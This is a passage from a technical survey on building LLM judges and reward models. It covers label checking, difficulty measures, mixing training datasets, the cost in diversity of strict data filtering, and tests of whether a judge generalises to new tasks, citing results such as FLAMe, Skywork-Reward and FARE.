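| Cause | Swap the order of the answers | Ask a stronger, unrelated judge | Consult people or an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers are about equally good | Verdicts stay mixed | It is divided too | People disagree |
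| The judge is guessing | Verdicts often follow position | It agrees with the label | They support the label |
| The label is wrong | Verdicts stay mixed | It consistently rejects the label | They contradict the label |

Swapping the order of the answers takes the least effort of these. A judge that always picks the first answer passes 100% of the time in one order and 0% in the other, which averages to 50%. The developer should therefore record pass rates separately for each order.

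The stronger judge is the most informative check that doesn't need a person, although it can also be wrong. In the HaluEval answers that Li, Miao and colleagues checked by hand, labels that two strong judges both rejected were nearly always unsupported. A developer could send only such cases to human readers, starting with pairs where one or two verdicts in eight match. If people disagree on a pair, a more specific rubric may make it usable. Otherwise, it is better to label it a tie or leave it out.

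A 50% success rate is most ambiguous in pairwise comparison, because a judge that guesses would also be right half the time. If a judge finds the one wrong step in a ten-step solution on half its attempts, it isn't guessing, since picking a step at random would succeed only 10% of the time.

### Measuring difficulty without verdicts

Sampling eight critiques for every example is expensive. A cheaper measure, instruction-following difficulty, needs only the probabilities that a model assigns to a judgment somebody has already written. Hu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training an LLM-as-a-Judge Model*, used it to select training data for Themis, a 14-billion-parameter judge that learned from GPT-4's critiques and verdicts. If Q is the judge's input and A is the teacher's judgment, the measure is

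L(A | Q) / L(A)

where L(A | Q) is the model's loss in predicting A after reading Q, and L(A) is its loss without Q. (The loss is the negative log probability, added up over the tokens.) If the loss is 300 without the input and 180 with it, the ratio is 0.6 and the input helps a good deal. If the input lowers the loss only to 285, the ratio is 0.95. Above 1, reading the input makes the judgment harder to predict, which suggests that the two don't belong together.

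Hu and colleagues observed that judgments with high ratios generally concerned cases that were hard to evaluate and required knowledge or close understanding. A high ratio could also come from a critique so vague that it would suit any answer, since reading the answer would then do little to help predict the critique. The original rule was to discard every judgment with a ratio above 1 and select from the rest, starting with the highest. Hu and colleagues discarded only those with a ratio more than three standard deviations above the average for their type of request.

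Adding more of GPT-4's judgments did not reliably improve the judge, so some method of selecting records was needed. With randomly picked records, the judge's combined score on two benchmarks peaked at 800 records. With either version of the difficulty rule, the score kept rising up to 3,200 records, and the relaxed version did better. Its best score was 0.4095, compared with 0.4005 for training on the full set of about 14,000 records.

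This result is useful mainly because it saves data, since training on under a quarter of the data worked slightly better than training on all of it. The gain in quality is too small to matter much, especially because Hu and colleagues had already tuned the proportions of different subjects. They attribute the poor scaling to flaws in the model-written data. FARE's judges also learned from model-written critiques, and from far more of them, but those critiques came mostly from the judge itself and had to reach a known label. In Themis, GPT-4 supplied both the critique and the verdict, so adding data also added more of GPT-4's mistakes.

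There is related evidence from models that write answers. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, asked which prompts are most useful for DPO. They had a model write five answers to each prompt, and used a reward model to estimate the probability that each answer would be preferred to each of the others. The variance of those probabilities is

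average of (probability − ½)²

over all the pairs. It is near zero when the answers are about equally good and can reach 0.25 when one answer in every pair is clearly better. Guo and colleagues proved that the size of a DPO update from one prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of this variance. Low variance therefore guarantees a small update, but high variance does not guarantee a large one, or one in a good direction.

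The main test compared models trained on the half of the prompts with the highest variance, a random half, and the half with the lowest variance. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and prompts from Chatbot Arena, their length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval were 36.2%, 33.6% and 32.9%, respectively. With UltraFeedback, they were 36.2%, 34.9% and 34.8%. In another experiment, training on only the top tenth of UltraFeedback gave an uncorrected win rate of 37.0%, slightly above the full dataset's best result of 36.5%.

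The idea carries over to judges if the "answers" are the judge's own sampled judgments. Suppose a right judgment always beats a wrong one, and two that are both right or both wrong tie. Two samples then differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and each pair that differs contributes ¼, so the preference variance is

p(1 − p) / 2

This is half the variance of the right-or-wrong reward, and it is also highest at a pass rate of 50%.

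Applying the measure directly to the answers being judged would have the opposite effect. High variance there means the reward model gives the answers clearly different scores, and such pairs are usually easy for a judge.

### Trying one dataset at a time

Scores for individual examples don't show whether training on the whole dataset will improve the judge on other data. The most direct way to find out is to train the judge on the dataset and test it on that other data.

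*Atla Selene Mini* describes how Atla ran trials on each candidate dataset separately to decide which to include. For four of the largest, Atla also scored the examples with an existing reward model and removed those below a threshold, which it chose through trial runs. To separate the effect of quality from the effect of size, it compared samples of equal size, such as 20,000 filtered examples against 20,000 random ones. Filtering helped some datasets considerably and others much less, so a single threshold for the whole pool would have been a poor choice.

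The subject of a dataset doesn't reliably predict what it will improve. Hu and colleagues trained ten judges, each on 800 records of a single type of request. All ten did better overall than the untrained model. Data about informative and professional writing improved judging on every type of request, while data about questions with definite answers made the judge worse on several other types. The judges trained on translation and on programming each got worse at judging that same subject. Hu and colleagues suspect that the labels in those two subjects were poor.

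Single-dataset trials can still mislead because datasets interact. Two datasets that teach the same thing may both do well alone, yet the second adds little once the first is in the mixture. A dataset that does badly alone may supply an evaluation task that the others lack. Testing every combination of 16 datasets would take 65,536 runs. A more practical check is to train on the full mixture, then retrain with one dataset left out at a time, which takes 17 runs in total.

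The proportions of different request types can matter more than the choice of examples. In further trials with 800 records, Hu and colleagues grouped the types of request by how they had affected the judge. When they cut the share of one group (open questions, creative writing and reading comprehension) from two-thirds to a half, the combined score fell from about 0.4 to 0.2. Unstable training may partly explain such a large drop from a modest change. The researchers found the effects of different proportions hard to predict and needed many trials to find a good mixture.

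### Tuning a mixture to one benchmark

Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Autoraters*, worked with far more datasets. Their collection, FLAMe, has 5.3 million human judgments divided into 102 training tasks. The basic FLAMe judge saw each task in proportion to its size, up to a cap of 65,536 examples. The team then made a second version, FLAMe-Opt-RM, with weights chosen to raise its RewardBench score:

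1. They took a judge partly trained on the basic mixture and trained it further on one task alone, for up to 3,000 steps. They repeated this from the same starting point for every task.
2. They rated each task's effect on five parts of RewardBench (ordinary chat, hard chat, mathematics, coding and safety). A clear and stable improvement earned +2, a slight one +1, no clear effect 0, and clear harm −1.
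3. Tasks with a total of at least 5 received a weight of 100,000. Those that helped most in a particular part received 30,000 for that part, and the remaining tasks received 3,000. A generally helpful task that was also among the best for hard chat and for safety therefore had a weight of 160,000.
4. The two most helpful tasks for each of hard chat, coding and safety received a fixed weight of 200,000.
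5. They trained a new judge on this mixture for 5,000 steps.

The team chose the weights by intuition and did little tuning. FLAMe-Opt-RM scored 87.0 on RewardBench, compared with 86.0 for the basic version, and used about 25 times fewer training examples. That saving excludes the trials, which could take 306,000 steps (102 trials of 3,000 steps each), while training the basic judge took 30,000. Vu and colleagues note that a developer needs to run the trials only once for each purpose and can use a smaller model for them.

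They also made FLAMe-RM with a much simpler method, training the basic judge for 50 more steps (about 400 examples) on an equal mixture of four pairwise datasets. The table compares all three versions with PaLM-2-24B, the model they were trained from.

| Test | PaLM-2-24B | FLAMe | FLAMe-Opt-RM | FLAMe-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 62.9 | 86.0 | 87.0 | 87.8 |
| Long-form answers (LFQA) | 70.3 | 74.2 | 69.5 | 72.7 |
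| Text continuations (ContrSearch) | 46.0 | 69.9 | 48.7 | 57.5 |
| Text continuations (RankGen) | 58.2 | 62.1 | 69.5 | 65.2 |
| Rating answers (HelpSteer) | 20.0 | 48.4 | 35.9 | 46.6 |
| Rating summaries (SummFeedback) | 13.3 | 48.0 | 52.3 | 53.1 |
| Average of all 12 benchmarks | 52.4 | 65.7 | 63.0 | 65.5 |

FLAMe-Opt-RM scored one point higher than the basic judge on RewardBench but 4.7 points lower on long-form answers. Across the 12 benchmarks, it did better on four, the same on one and worse on seven. Vu and colleagues take its results on other tasks as a sign that it did not overfit to RewardBench. It is still a capable judge, but a developer who wanted a general one would have been better off with the original mixture.

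Several of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Each task outside RewardBench had at most 256 sampled examples, so the drop on long-form answers comes to about 12 examples. The one-point rise on RewardBench is also close to what chance could produce. The 21-point drop on ContrSearch is much harder to attribute to chance.

The new weights may not have caused all the losses. FLAMe-Opt-RM trained on far less data than FLAMe, and it still beat PaLM-2-24B on ContrSearch and HelpSteer, so on those two it improved less than FLAMe did rather than getting worse. The right comparison would be FLAMe stopped after 5,000 steps, but Vu and colleagues report those results only for parts of RewardBench. FLAMe-RM, which kept FLAMe's long training, gained more on RewardBench and kept nearly all of FLAMe's overall average.

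Long-form answers seem to be a weak point for other trained judges too. *Atla Selene Mini* reports that training raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten of eleven benchmarks, including from 0.750 to 0.891 on RewardBench, but lowered it from 0.730 to 0.688 on LFQA.

Vu and colleagues tuned their training mixture directly on RewardBench because it has no separate development set, meaning examples set aside for such choices. They looked for a substitute among their other tests, but scores on those tests correlated only weakly with RewardBench scores. A developer in the same position could split RewardBench, choose the mixture on one half and report the score on the other, so that tuning doesn't inflate the reported score. To protect the judge's other abilities, the developer would also need to limit how far its scores may drop on a few different evaluation tasks.

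### Verdict-only examples and general instructions

The mixture also balances examples that include a critique with those that give only a verdict. Atla used 30% verdict-only examples for Selene Mini and adopted the idea of including them from an earlier judge. Xu and colleagues tested five shares of verdict-only examples for FARE.

| Verdict-only share | FARE-8B, pairwise | FARE-8B, ProcessBench | FARE-20B, pairwise | FARE-20B, ProcessBench |
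|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 61.4 | 52.1 | 72.5 | 83.6 |
| 40% | 61.1 | 58.0 | 70.8 | 82.5 |
| 50% | 61.6 | 56.9 | 72.0 | 83.0 |
| 60% | 62.3 | 54.7 | 72.6 | 84.4 |
| 70% | 62.7 | 56.5 | 71.6 | 84.7 |

They chose 40% for the smaller judge and 60% for the larger one, but average scores barely differ between the options. For the smaller judge, 40% beat 70% by only 0.01 points. Its pairwise score rises slightly with more verdict-only examples, as one would expect if they improve the decision itself, but the rest of the table shows no clear pattern. Any share in this range seems acceptable, except perhaps 30% for a small judge that has to find wrong steps. The trials don't show whether verdict-only examples are needed at all, because every trial included them.

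The larger judge's base model, gpt-oss-20B, normally writes some private reasoning before it replies, so deleting the critique still leaves that reasoning in the example. Removing both worked better than removing the critique alone, raising the pairwise average from 67.8 to 69.8 and the ProcessBench score from 81.6 to 82.6.

Some developers also mix in general instruction data unrelated to judging. A judge has to follow whatever rubric and output format the user supplies, and long training on a few fixed formats can weaken that ability. When Hu and colleagues gave their Themis prompts to two older judges, Auto-J returned no valid evaluations and CritiqueLLM-6B completed only about 70% of the evaluations.

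Vu and colleagues included human-written answers from general instruction datasets to preserve this ability in FLAMe, but they don't report a version trained without them. Xu and colleagues suspect that a short period of general training before the judge data would have improved FARE, but they didn't try it.

Slightly more evidence supports varying the judge data itself. Hu and colleagues reworded the criteria in Themis's prompts, left some criteria out at random and converted the scores to other scales. The judge's average error on a five-point scale fell from 0.699 to 0.684 on one benchmark and from 0.703 to 0.676 on the other. The gains are small, but the team made these changes so that users could write their own prompts, and accuracy could easily have fallen.

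## How strictly to filter, and what strictness costs in diversity

A filter that drops examples when their labels disagree with a checker's verdicts loses the largest number of good examples where the checker is weakest, and each additional check removes more of them. Stricter filtering therefore gives cleaner labels but a less diverse training set.

### The trade-off in the invented pool

Suppose the developer now runs four independent checks on every pair in the invented pool and chooses how many must agree with the label. As before, each check is right on 90% of chat pairs and 60% of mathematics pairs.

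| Checks that must agree | Chat kept | Mathematics kept | Mathematics share of the set | Wrong chat labels | Wrong mathematics labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80,000 | 20,000 | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| At least 1 | 74,744 | 19,280 | 20.5% | 3.7% | 9.0% |
| At least 2 | 72,152 | 15,824 | 18.0% | 0.6% | 6.6% |
| At least 3 | 68,264 | 8,912 | 11.5% | 0.04% | 4.0% |
| All 4 | 47,240 | 2,384 | 4.8% | under 0.01% | 2.1% |

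A single check left 6.9% of the mathematics labels wrong, and four unanimous checks bring that down to 2.1%. But mathematics shrinks from a fifth of the set to less than a twentieth. If a check is right with probability a on mathematics and c on chat, then k unanimous checks multiply the ratio of correctly labelled mathematics pairs to correctly labelled chat pairs by

(a / c)ᵏ

which here is (2/3)ᵏ, so mathematics loses a third of its relative weight with every check.

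Each added check also discards more correct labels for every wrong one it removes. On mathematics, the ratio is 6 to 1 for the first check and about 20 to 1 for the fourth. On chat, it starts at 1 to 1 but climbs much faster, because so few wrong labels remain. A third unanimous check on chat removes 72 wrong labels and 5,832 correct ones.

Requiring two of four checks to agree works better than using a single check, because it keeps more pairs in both subjects and leaves fewer wrong labels. However, the developer needs four times as many verdicts. The gain also depends on the checks being independent, which four samples from one model usually aren't.

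A similar loss occurs within mathematics. Suppose the checker is right on 70% of the easier half of the mathematics pairs and guesses on the harder half. Requiring four unanimous checks then discards most of the harder half, which makes up only 22% of the mathematics that remains. A tenth of its remaining labels are still wrong, as at the start, because guessing removes right and wrong labels at the same rate.

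### Ways to keep the hard examples

The developer can set a separate threshold for each group. Requiring three agreeing checks on chat and two on mathematics keeps 84,088 pairs, of which 19% are mathematics, but 6.6% of the mathematics labels are still wrong. If the developer instead applied the strictest rule to every group and then cut chat pairs until mathematics was again a fifth of the set, only 11,920 pairs would remain.

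Using a stronger checker for the weak group is usually better than requiring more checks to agree. One check that is right on 80% of mathematics pairs would keep 14,800 of them with 2.7% of the labels wrong. Four checks that are each right on 60% of pairs, and must all agree, would give nearly the same error rate but keep only 2,384 pairs.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested how the way data is checked affects reward models, rather than judge models. They started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 on their benchmarks and added data that human annotators had checked under different conditions. When the annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, the average rose to 71.4. When they also had notes from a language model on what a good answer should contain, it rose to 72.1. When they could also use search engines, run code and consult other models,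 it reached 74.2. The three batches contained different data with similar content, and reward models trained on them beforehand had scored within 0.6 points of one another. In a related test, filtering by language models alone added 0.1.

Down-weighting keeps doubtful examples but makes them count less in training. The developer multiplies each example's loss by a weight between 0 and 1. If q is the chance that a pairwise label is wrong, one simple weight is 1 − 2q, which falls to zero when the label is no better than a coin flip. In the invented pool, mathematics pairs that fail all four checks still have a 64% chance of a correct label, so deleting them removes more correct labels than wrong ones. With this formula, each would get a weight of 0.28. Andrei (2025), in *How to build a general purpose LLM evaluator*, mentions re-weighting by reward-model score as a less common strategy but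 gives no results for judges.

A chat pair that fails all four checks almost certainly has a wrong label, so the developer can reverse the label instead of deleting the pair. Liu, Zeng and colleagues did this with preference pairs that their filters had rejected. Adding the reversed pairs to 26 million curated pairs raised the average score of their eight-billion-parameter reward model from 85.8 to 88.6, though some of that gain may come from having more data. Reversing the mathematics pairs that fail every check would do harm, since most of those labels were right.

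### Thresholds on a reward model's score

Some developers filter by the score a reward model gives the answers. This takes little compute, because a reward model needs only one pass over each answer and generates no critique. However, the score is the reward model's estimate of an answer's quality, not a measure of whether the label is right.

For pairs, the developer also has to choose whether to threshold the gap between the two answers' scores or their average. If one pair scores 0.9 and 0.1 and another scores 0.8 and 0.7, a threshold on the gap would favour the first, and the judge would train mostly on obvious differences. A threshold on the average would favour the second. *Skywork-Reward* ranked pairs by the average, which kept a range of gaps.

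Most of its candidates came from Magpie, a family of datasets in which language models write both the questions and the answers. A reward model called ArmoRM had scored five answers to each question, and each pair consisted of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. ArmoRM's scores therefore determined both the label and whether the pair was kept, so this threshold could not catch ArmoRM's labelling mistakes.

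The team kept the top 30% of mathematics pairs, the top 30% of coding pairs and the top 10% of everything else, which left about 60,000 of 344,000 pairs. Mathematics rose from roughly 29% of the Magpie pairs to 50%. Using different cut-offs for different subjects can therefore change the mix of subjects considerably.

The range of models that supplied the answers narrowed much more. ArmoRM often rated answers from a small Llama model above those from larger ones. The team attributed this to a bias in the scorer and manually subtracted 0.1 from the small model's scores and 0.05 from those of an older large model. Selection then kept 42 of the small model's 98,000 pairs and 2,030 of the older model's 98,000. At a strict cut-off, a small shift in a group's scores, whether from a biased scorer or from the correction, can remove nearly the whole group.

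### Comparisons at a fixed size

A filtered set is smaller than the original, so a fair test of the filter compares the filtered set with a random sample of the same size. *Atla Selene Mini* reports this comparison for judge data, where filtering with ArmoRM helped some datasets much more than others. The team measured accuracy on held-out pairwise data and correlation with the labels on held-out ratings.

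This is good evidence that score thresholds can improve judge data. It is less informative about diversity, because each trial used a single dataset and the team did not measure how varied the examples that passed the threshold were. A threshold could help on every dataset separately and still leave the combined set too narrow.

*Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) made a similar comparison for a model that writes answers, using filtered and random subsets of increasing size. The filtered subsets mostly did better, though random ones sometimes caught up at middle sizes. Scores rose, fell and rose again as the subsets grew. The paper's explanation is that the first examples were the best and the next ones were worse, but eventually there were enough examples to make up for the lower quality.

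The clearest test of several levels of strictness comes from pretraining, a much earlier stage than judge training. In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) trained small German language models from scratch on filtered web text. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens in total, so they repeated the smaller filtered sets several times.

| Filter | Share of documents that pass | Times the model read the set | Average of six benchmarks | LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) |
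|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random sample) | – | 1 | 34.4 | 33.5 |
| Coherent text | 60.6% | 1 | 36.5 | 38.3 |
| Informative text | 8.8% | 1.5 | 38.0 | 38.5 |
| Educational text | 6.1% | 3.0 | 38.6 | 36.5 |
| All three | 5.1% | 3.6 | 39.2 | 37.6 |
| Another team's quality filter | 14.2% | 4.8 | 33.1 | 29.8 |

The average score rises with every step in strictness. The strictest set beat the random sample by 4.9 points, and it stayed ahead when the researchers doubled the training and the model read the set about seven times. But the average hides a weakness on LAMBADA, where the educational filter did worse than the two looser ones. The stricter filters favour textbook-like writing, which is not what LAMBADA tests.

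The filter in the last row kept fewer documents than the coherence filter and still did worse than random selection. Aynetdinov and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of the smaller models that did the filtering, although the documents it kept were also much shorter.

These results may not carry over to judges. Unlike web documents, labelled pairs contain verdicts, which a judge could memorise if it is trained on the same pair seven times.

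### Comparisons in which the size changes too

*Skywork-Reward* compared its full collection of 378,000 pairs, which included other datasets besides Magpie, with the 82,000 pairs it selected. Reward models trained on the smaller set scored higher on RewardBench, at 93.8 versus 92.6 for the 27-billion-parameter model and 92.5 versus 91.8 for the eight-billion-parameter model. Scores improved most on hard chat questions. Reasoning scores fell slightly for both models, even though mathematics made up a larger share of the smaller set.

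The smaller set performed better, so quantity can't explain the improvement. The change in mix may explain some of it, because selection also cut Magpie from 93% of the collection to 73%, which gave the other datasets more influence. Training on a random 82,000 pairs with the same proportions would have shown whether selecting by score helped.

A later experiment suggests that the cut-off was too strict in places. The team cleaned the selected set further, down to 66,000 pairs, and then added back 20,000 carefully chosen pairs from the Magpie data they had discarded. This raised the two models' scores from 96.3 to 96.8 and from 94.9 to 95.5. The team did not know whether such high scores reflected a better model or a closer fit to RewardBench.

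The same team benefited from a strict filter on safety data. Training on all the adversarial safety pairs harmed the model's general judgment more than it improved safety. The team then kept only the pairs that an earlier version of the model had judged correctly, which improved safety with almost no loss elsewhere. Anyone selecting for difficulty would have considered the rejected pairs valuable.

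Filters on difficulty can also be too strict. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write answers, with a judge checking each answer against a rubric. They tried three filters, each of which kept only questions whose pass rate fell within a certain band. The pass rate is the share of the starting model's attempts that met the rubric.

| Pass-rate band | Examples | Hard prompts | Creative writing | Legal reasoning |
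|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| 10–30% | 3,500 | 69.9 | 35.1 | 41.7 |
| 20–50% | 8,000 | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| 40–60% | 7,600 | 70.3 | 37.1 | 42.9 |

The hardest band did worst overall, though it was slightly ahead of the middle band on legal reasoning. It also had fewer than half as many examples, so the comparison doesn't show whether difficulty or scarcity caused the poor result. The other two bands are close in size, and neither is better on every test. Having some filter mattered more than where its cutoffs were. In a separate trial, removing the filter lowered the score on the hard prompts by 6.8 points.

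A filter meant to protect diversity can also be too strict. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, Lingo and Chhajer (2026) had a language model write exam questions and steered it towards new topics. They rejected any question whose embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.85 to that of an earlier one, and trained a small text classifier to sort the rest into categories. The questions were so varied that most categories had fewer than ten examples. Dropping those categories left 197 training examples, and the classifier scored 1.2% on F1, a measure of accuracy across classes.

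In a version limited to five categories, relaxing the similarity threshold from 0.85 to 0.90 raised the number of training examples from 54 to 164 and F1 from 12.7% to 44.9%. These scores are unreliable because each classifier's test questions came from its own filtered set, and the 0.85 classifier had only 14. On packaging ideas, the same relaxation roughly halved the score, because it admitted more categories and left few examples in each. A judge's training set would have the same problem if it covered dozens of rubrics with only a handful of examples each.

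### Small selected sets and very large ones

Andrei divides judge developers into minimalists, who filter strictly and train on little data, and maximalists, who mostly scale up their data. Both approaches have produced good and bad results. Among the maximalists, SFR-Judge scored 92.7 on RewardBench with 680,000 examples, but CompassJudger-1 scored only 85.4 with 900,000. Among the minimalists, the Skywork reward model scored 94.3 with 80,000 examples, while Flow Judge, trained on 7,500, led no benchmark.

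Among judges that write critiques, RISE-Judge looks like the strongest case for a small training set. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, trained it on 40,000 examples, and it matched SFR-Judge's score of 92.7 at less than half the size. They filtered the critiques for SFT strictly, having GPT-4o judge each pair in both orders and keeping critiques only from pairs it got right both times.

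But RISE-Judge still used the pairs that failed the filter. After SFT, the judge wrote six judgments for each of them, and the right and wrong ones became contrasting outputs for DPO. These pairs make up half of the 40,000 examples, and much of the gain seems to come from them. SFT alone gave 87.7, barely above the 87.0 of the ordinary chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, while DPO alone brought that chat model to 91.8. DPO is a different training method, so the data may not explain the whole gain, but the rejected pairs clearly had some value. RISE-Judge is better evidence for sorting examples between training stages than for discarding the difficult ones.

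Yu, Sun and colleagues trained judges on different amounts of data from the same sources. Scores generally rose up to 20,000 SFT and 20,000 DPO examples, but doubling the DPO data after that made no clear difference. They measured this only on RewardBench, which is poorly suited to detecting the benefits of wider coverage.

FARE and the Skywork-Reward-V2 models are at the other extreme. FARE has 2.5 million examples and a lenient filter that requires only one correct verdict in four, while the Skywork models have 26 million pairs. In an early version of the Skywork project, Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve their starting reward model, whereas scores kept rising as they added curated pairs. With about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the pairs collected for that version, their model outscored the best earlier open reward model, which was nearly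 nine times larger.

The two generations of Skywork models allow a closer comparison, since both include a version built on Llama-3.1-8B and trained with the same kind of loss. As the training set grew from about 80,000 pairs to 26 million, the RewardBench score rose only from 93.1 to 96.4, while the average across seven benchmarks rose from 69.1 to 85.8. Judged on RewardBench alone, size would seem to matter little. But the labels also improved between generations, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

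Comparisons between different teams' recipes are much weaker evidence. The starting models differ so much that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, with no judge training, outscores the 32-billion-parameter CompassJudger-1. The training methods, the sources of labels and the tests differ too. FARE's main results use consistent accuracy, which reward models don't need because they score each answer separately.

The recipes aren't independent either. RISE-Judge took many of its pairs from the 80,000 in the first Skywork set, and Skywork-Reward-V2 used that set as its starting point. The small sets also depend on large ones, because somebody had to collect hundreds of thousands of pairs before a strict filter could select good ones. The dispute over small and large sets is therefore mostly about how much of a large pool to keep, which a developer can test directly.

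### Testing a threshold

No published judge study seems to vary the strictness of a filter and also measure the diversity of what survives. A developer can run the experiment on a small model:

1. **Set aside test examples from every group before filtering**, with labels from a source that doesn't share the checker's errors.
2. **Filter the remaining pool at several thresholds**, including no filter at all. At each one, record how many examples survive in each group and, within groups, how many hard ones.
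3. **Train on equal numbers in the original proportions.** In the invented pool, the strictest rule leaves 2,384 mathematics pairs, so every set would have those and 9,536 chat pairs. Differences between these judges come from the labels and from which examples survive within each subject.
4. **Train on equal numbers in whatever proportions the filter leaves.** Comparing these judges with those from step 3 shows the cost of losing mathematics.
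5. **Train on everything that survives**, since a lenient filter's extra examples are part of its advantage.

The test set has to stay the same when comparing stricter and looser filters. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026) required one, two or three language models to agree on each example in a text-classification task, which left 16,147, 9,312 and 6,438 examples. Accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.1%, but the paper measured it on the examples that remained. Examples on which three models agree are probably easier, so the rise doesn't show that stricter filtering trains a better model.

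Developers should also examine results separately for each group. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a model was trained to use websites on 2,322 recorded attempts that a judge had marked as successful. It completed 41.5% of test tasks, against 37.0% for a model trained on all 2,999 attempts. Filtering helped on four kinds of site, by up to 7.5 points, but on Reddit the model trained on all attempts did 2.2 points better. A difference that small could easily be chance. With 500 test examples in a group, a judge's accuracy is uncertain by about four points either way, so developers should repeat the training runs before giving a group its own threshold.

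## Testing whether the judge works on other tasks

High accuracy on examples held back from the training pool shows only that a judge works on examples like those it was trained on. People who download a judge usually want it for a different task, with its own subject and criteria, and often a different form of verdict.

### Changing one thing at a time

A new use can differ from a judge's training in subject, evaluation task, rubric or prompt format. Suppose a judge has learned only to compare pairs of answers to chat or mathematics prompts, using rubrics that reward completeness. Each row below describes a use that differs from that training in only one of these ways.

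| What changes | Test |
|---|---|
| Subject | Compare answers to legal questions |
| Evaluation task | Rate single chat answers from 1 to 5 for completeness |
| Rubric | Compare chat answers under a rubric that rewards brevity |
| Prompt format | Compare the same chat answers, with the prompt rewritten as JSON |

To hold out a subject such as law, the developer has to leave out every dataset that covers it and remove any stray examples from the mixed chat collections. Holding back a random tenth of the legal questions would be a much easier test, because the judge would still have trained on the rest.

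Evaluation tasks are harder to hold out because developers derive one task's data from another's. If they have also turned each mathematics pair into two verification examples, excluding the "verification datasets" still leaves verification examples in the judge's training data.

A rubric test needs pairs for which the two rubrics require opposite verdicts. If the new rubric only rewords the old one, a judge that ignores rubrics altogether will pass. Other criteria in the same prompt can also affect a verdict. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) sets out what an ideal judge would do. If M(c, R)[r] is the verdict on criterion r when judge M reads conversation c with the set of criteria R, then

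M(c, R)[r] = M(c, R′)[r]

for any two sets R and R′ that contain r. A developer can check this by asking about each criterion alone and then together with the others.

A score on a held-out test doesn't measure transfer by itself, since the starting model may already have been good at the task. The developer needs three scores: the starting model's, the judge's, and that of a second judge whose training included the held-out kind of example. The share of the possible gain that transfers is

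(judge trained without it − starting model) / (judge trained with it − starting model)

If the three models score 60, 65 and 80, a quarter of the gain transfers.

The developer should also work out what a judge would score by always giving the same answer. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a judge that compares embeddings instead of writing text. It scored 0.581 on one benchmark, significantly better than random guessing, but it had given the same answer every time, and that answer matched 58.1% of the labels. The developer should also count unreadable outputs separately from wrong answers, because formatting a correct verdict wrongly is a much smaller problem than picking the wrong answer.

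### The case against fine-tuned judges

In March 2024, Huang, Qu and colleagues published the best-known sceptical study, *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, which tested four judges from 2023 on one another's test sets. JudgeLM and PandaLM had been trained on pairwise comparison, Prometheus on rating single responses, and Auto-J on both.

| | JudgeLM's test (pairwise) | PandaLM's test (pairwise) | Auto-J's test (pairwise) | Prometheus's test (ratings) |
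|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 |

The last column gives the correlation with the reference ratings. On its own test, Prometheus beat GPT-4, but it did very poorly at comparing answers. It did better when it rated each answer separately and software compared the ratings, though it still reached only 54.2% on JudgeLM's test.

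Most of the drop in scores in this table comes from changing the evaluation task. JudgeLM did almost as well on PandaLM's test as PandaLM itself, and Auto-J did better. Auto-J was also the only one of the four judges with respectable scores on both kinds of test. This weakly suggests that training on several tasks helps, but Auto-J's size may also explain the result, since it was nearly twice as large as JudgeLM and PandaLM.

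Huang and colleagues then changed the rubric, prompting Auto-J to look only for hallucinations in HaluEval's question-answering data. It scored 58.3%, compared with 59.6% under its ordinary prompt. HaluEval's labels are unreliable, but GPT-4 reached 72.5% on them. The new instructions seem to have had little effect on Auto-J, although on one set of safety comparisons the specific prompt raised its accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%.

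The judges also handled new prompt formats poorly. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt cut JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 68.2% to 41.1%. When prompted to reason before giving a verdict, JudgeLM and PandaLM kept to the output format they had learned in training.

All four judges also did poorly when the wrong answer looked better than the right one. On the adversarial parts of the LLMBar benchmark, which test this, they scored between 16.5% and 46.8%, while GPT-4 scored between 64.2% and 76.6%.

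To explain these results, Huang and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small text classifier that can't write critiques, on the same data. DeBERTa has about a twentieth as many parameters as the language model they trained for comparison. It still scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, compared with the language model's 82.4%, and did slightly better than the language model on Prometheus's ratings. It fell well behind only on Auto-J's test, possibly because many of the inputs exceeded its length limit. Huang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning on one task had turned the judges into task-specific classifiers.

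The DeBERTa result shows only that a classifier is enough to pass these judges' own tests. The evidence that the language models had lost their other abilities comes from the changed prompts, and it is fairly convincing for these four models. All four were LLaMA models or close relatives from 2023, trained on one or two evaluation tasks with fixed templates, so the finding may not hold for later judges with broader training.

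Huang and colleagues also found that narrow judges can be useful in combination with GPT-4. They estimated a judge's confidence from its word probabilities, corrected for those of the model it was trained from, and sent the less confident half of the examples to GPT-4. This raised JudgeLM's average accuracy on four tests from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to the 78.9% that GPT-4 reached alone. GPT-4 had supplied the labels for one of those tests, which slightly inflates the combined score.

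### The reply from multi-task training

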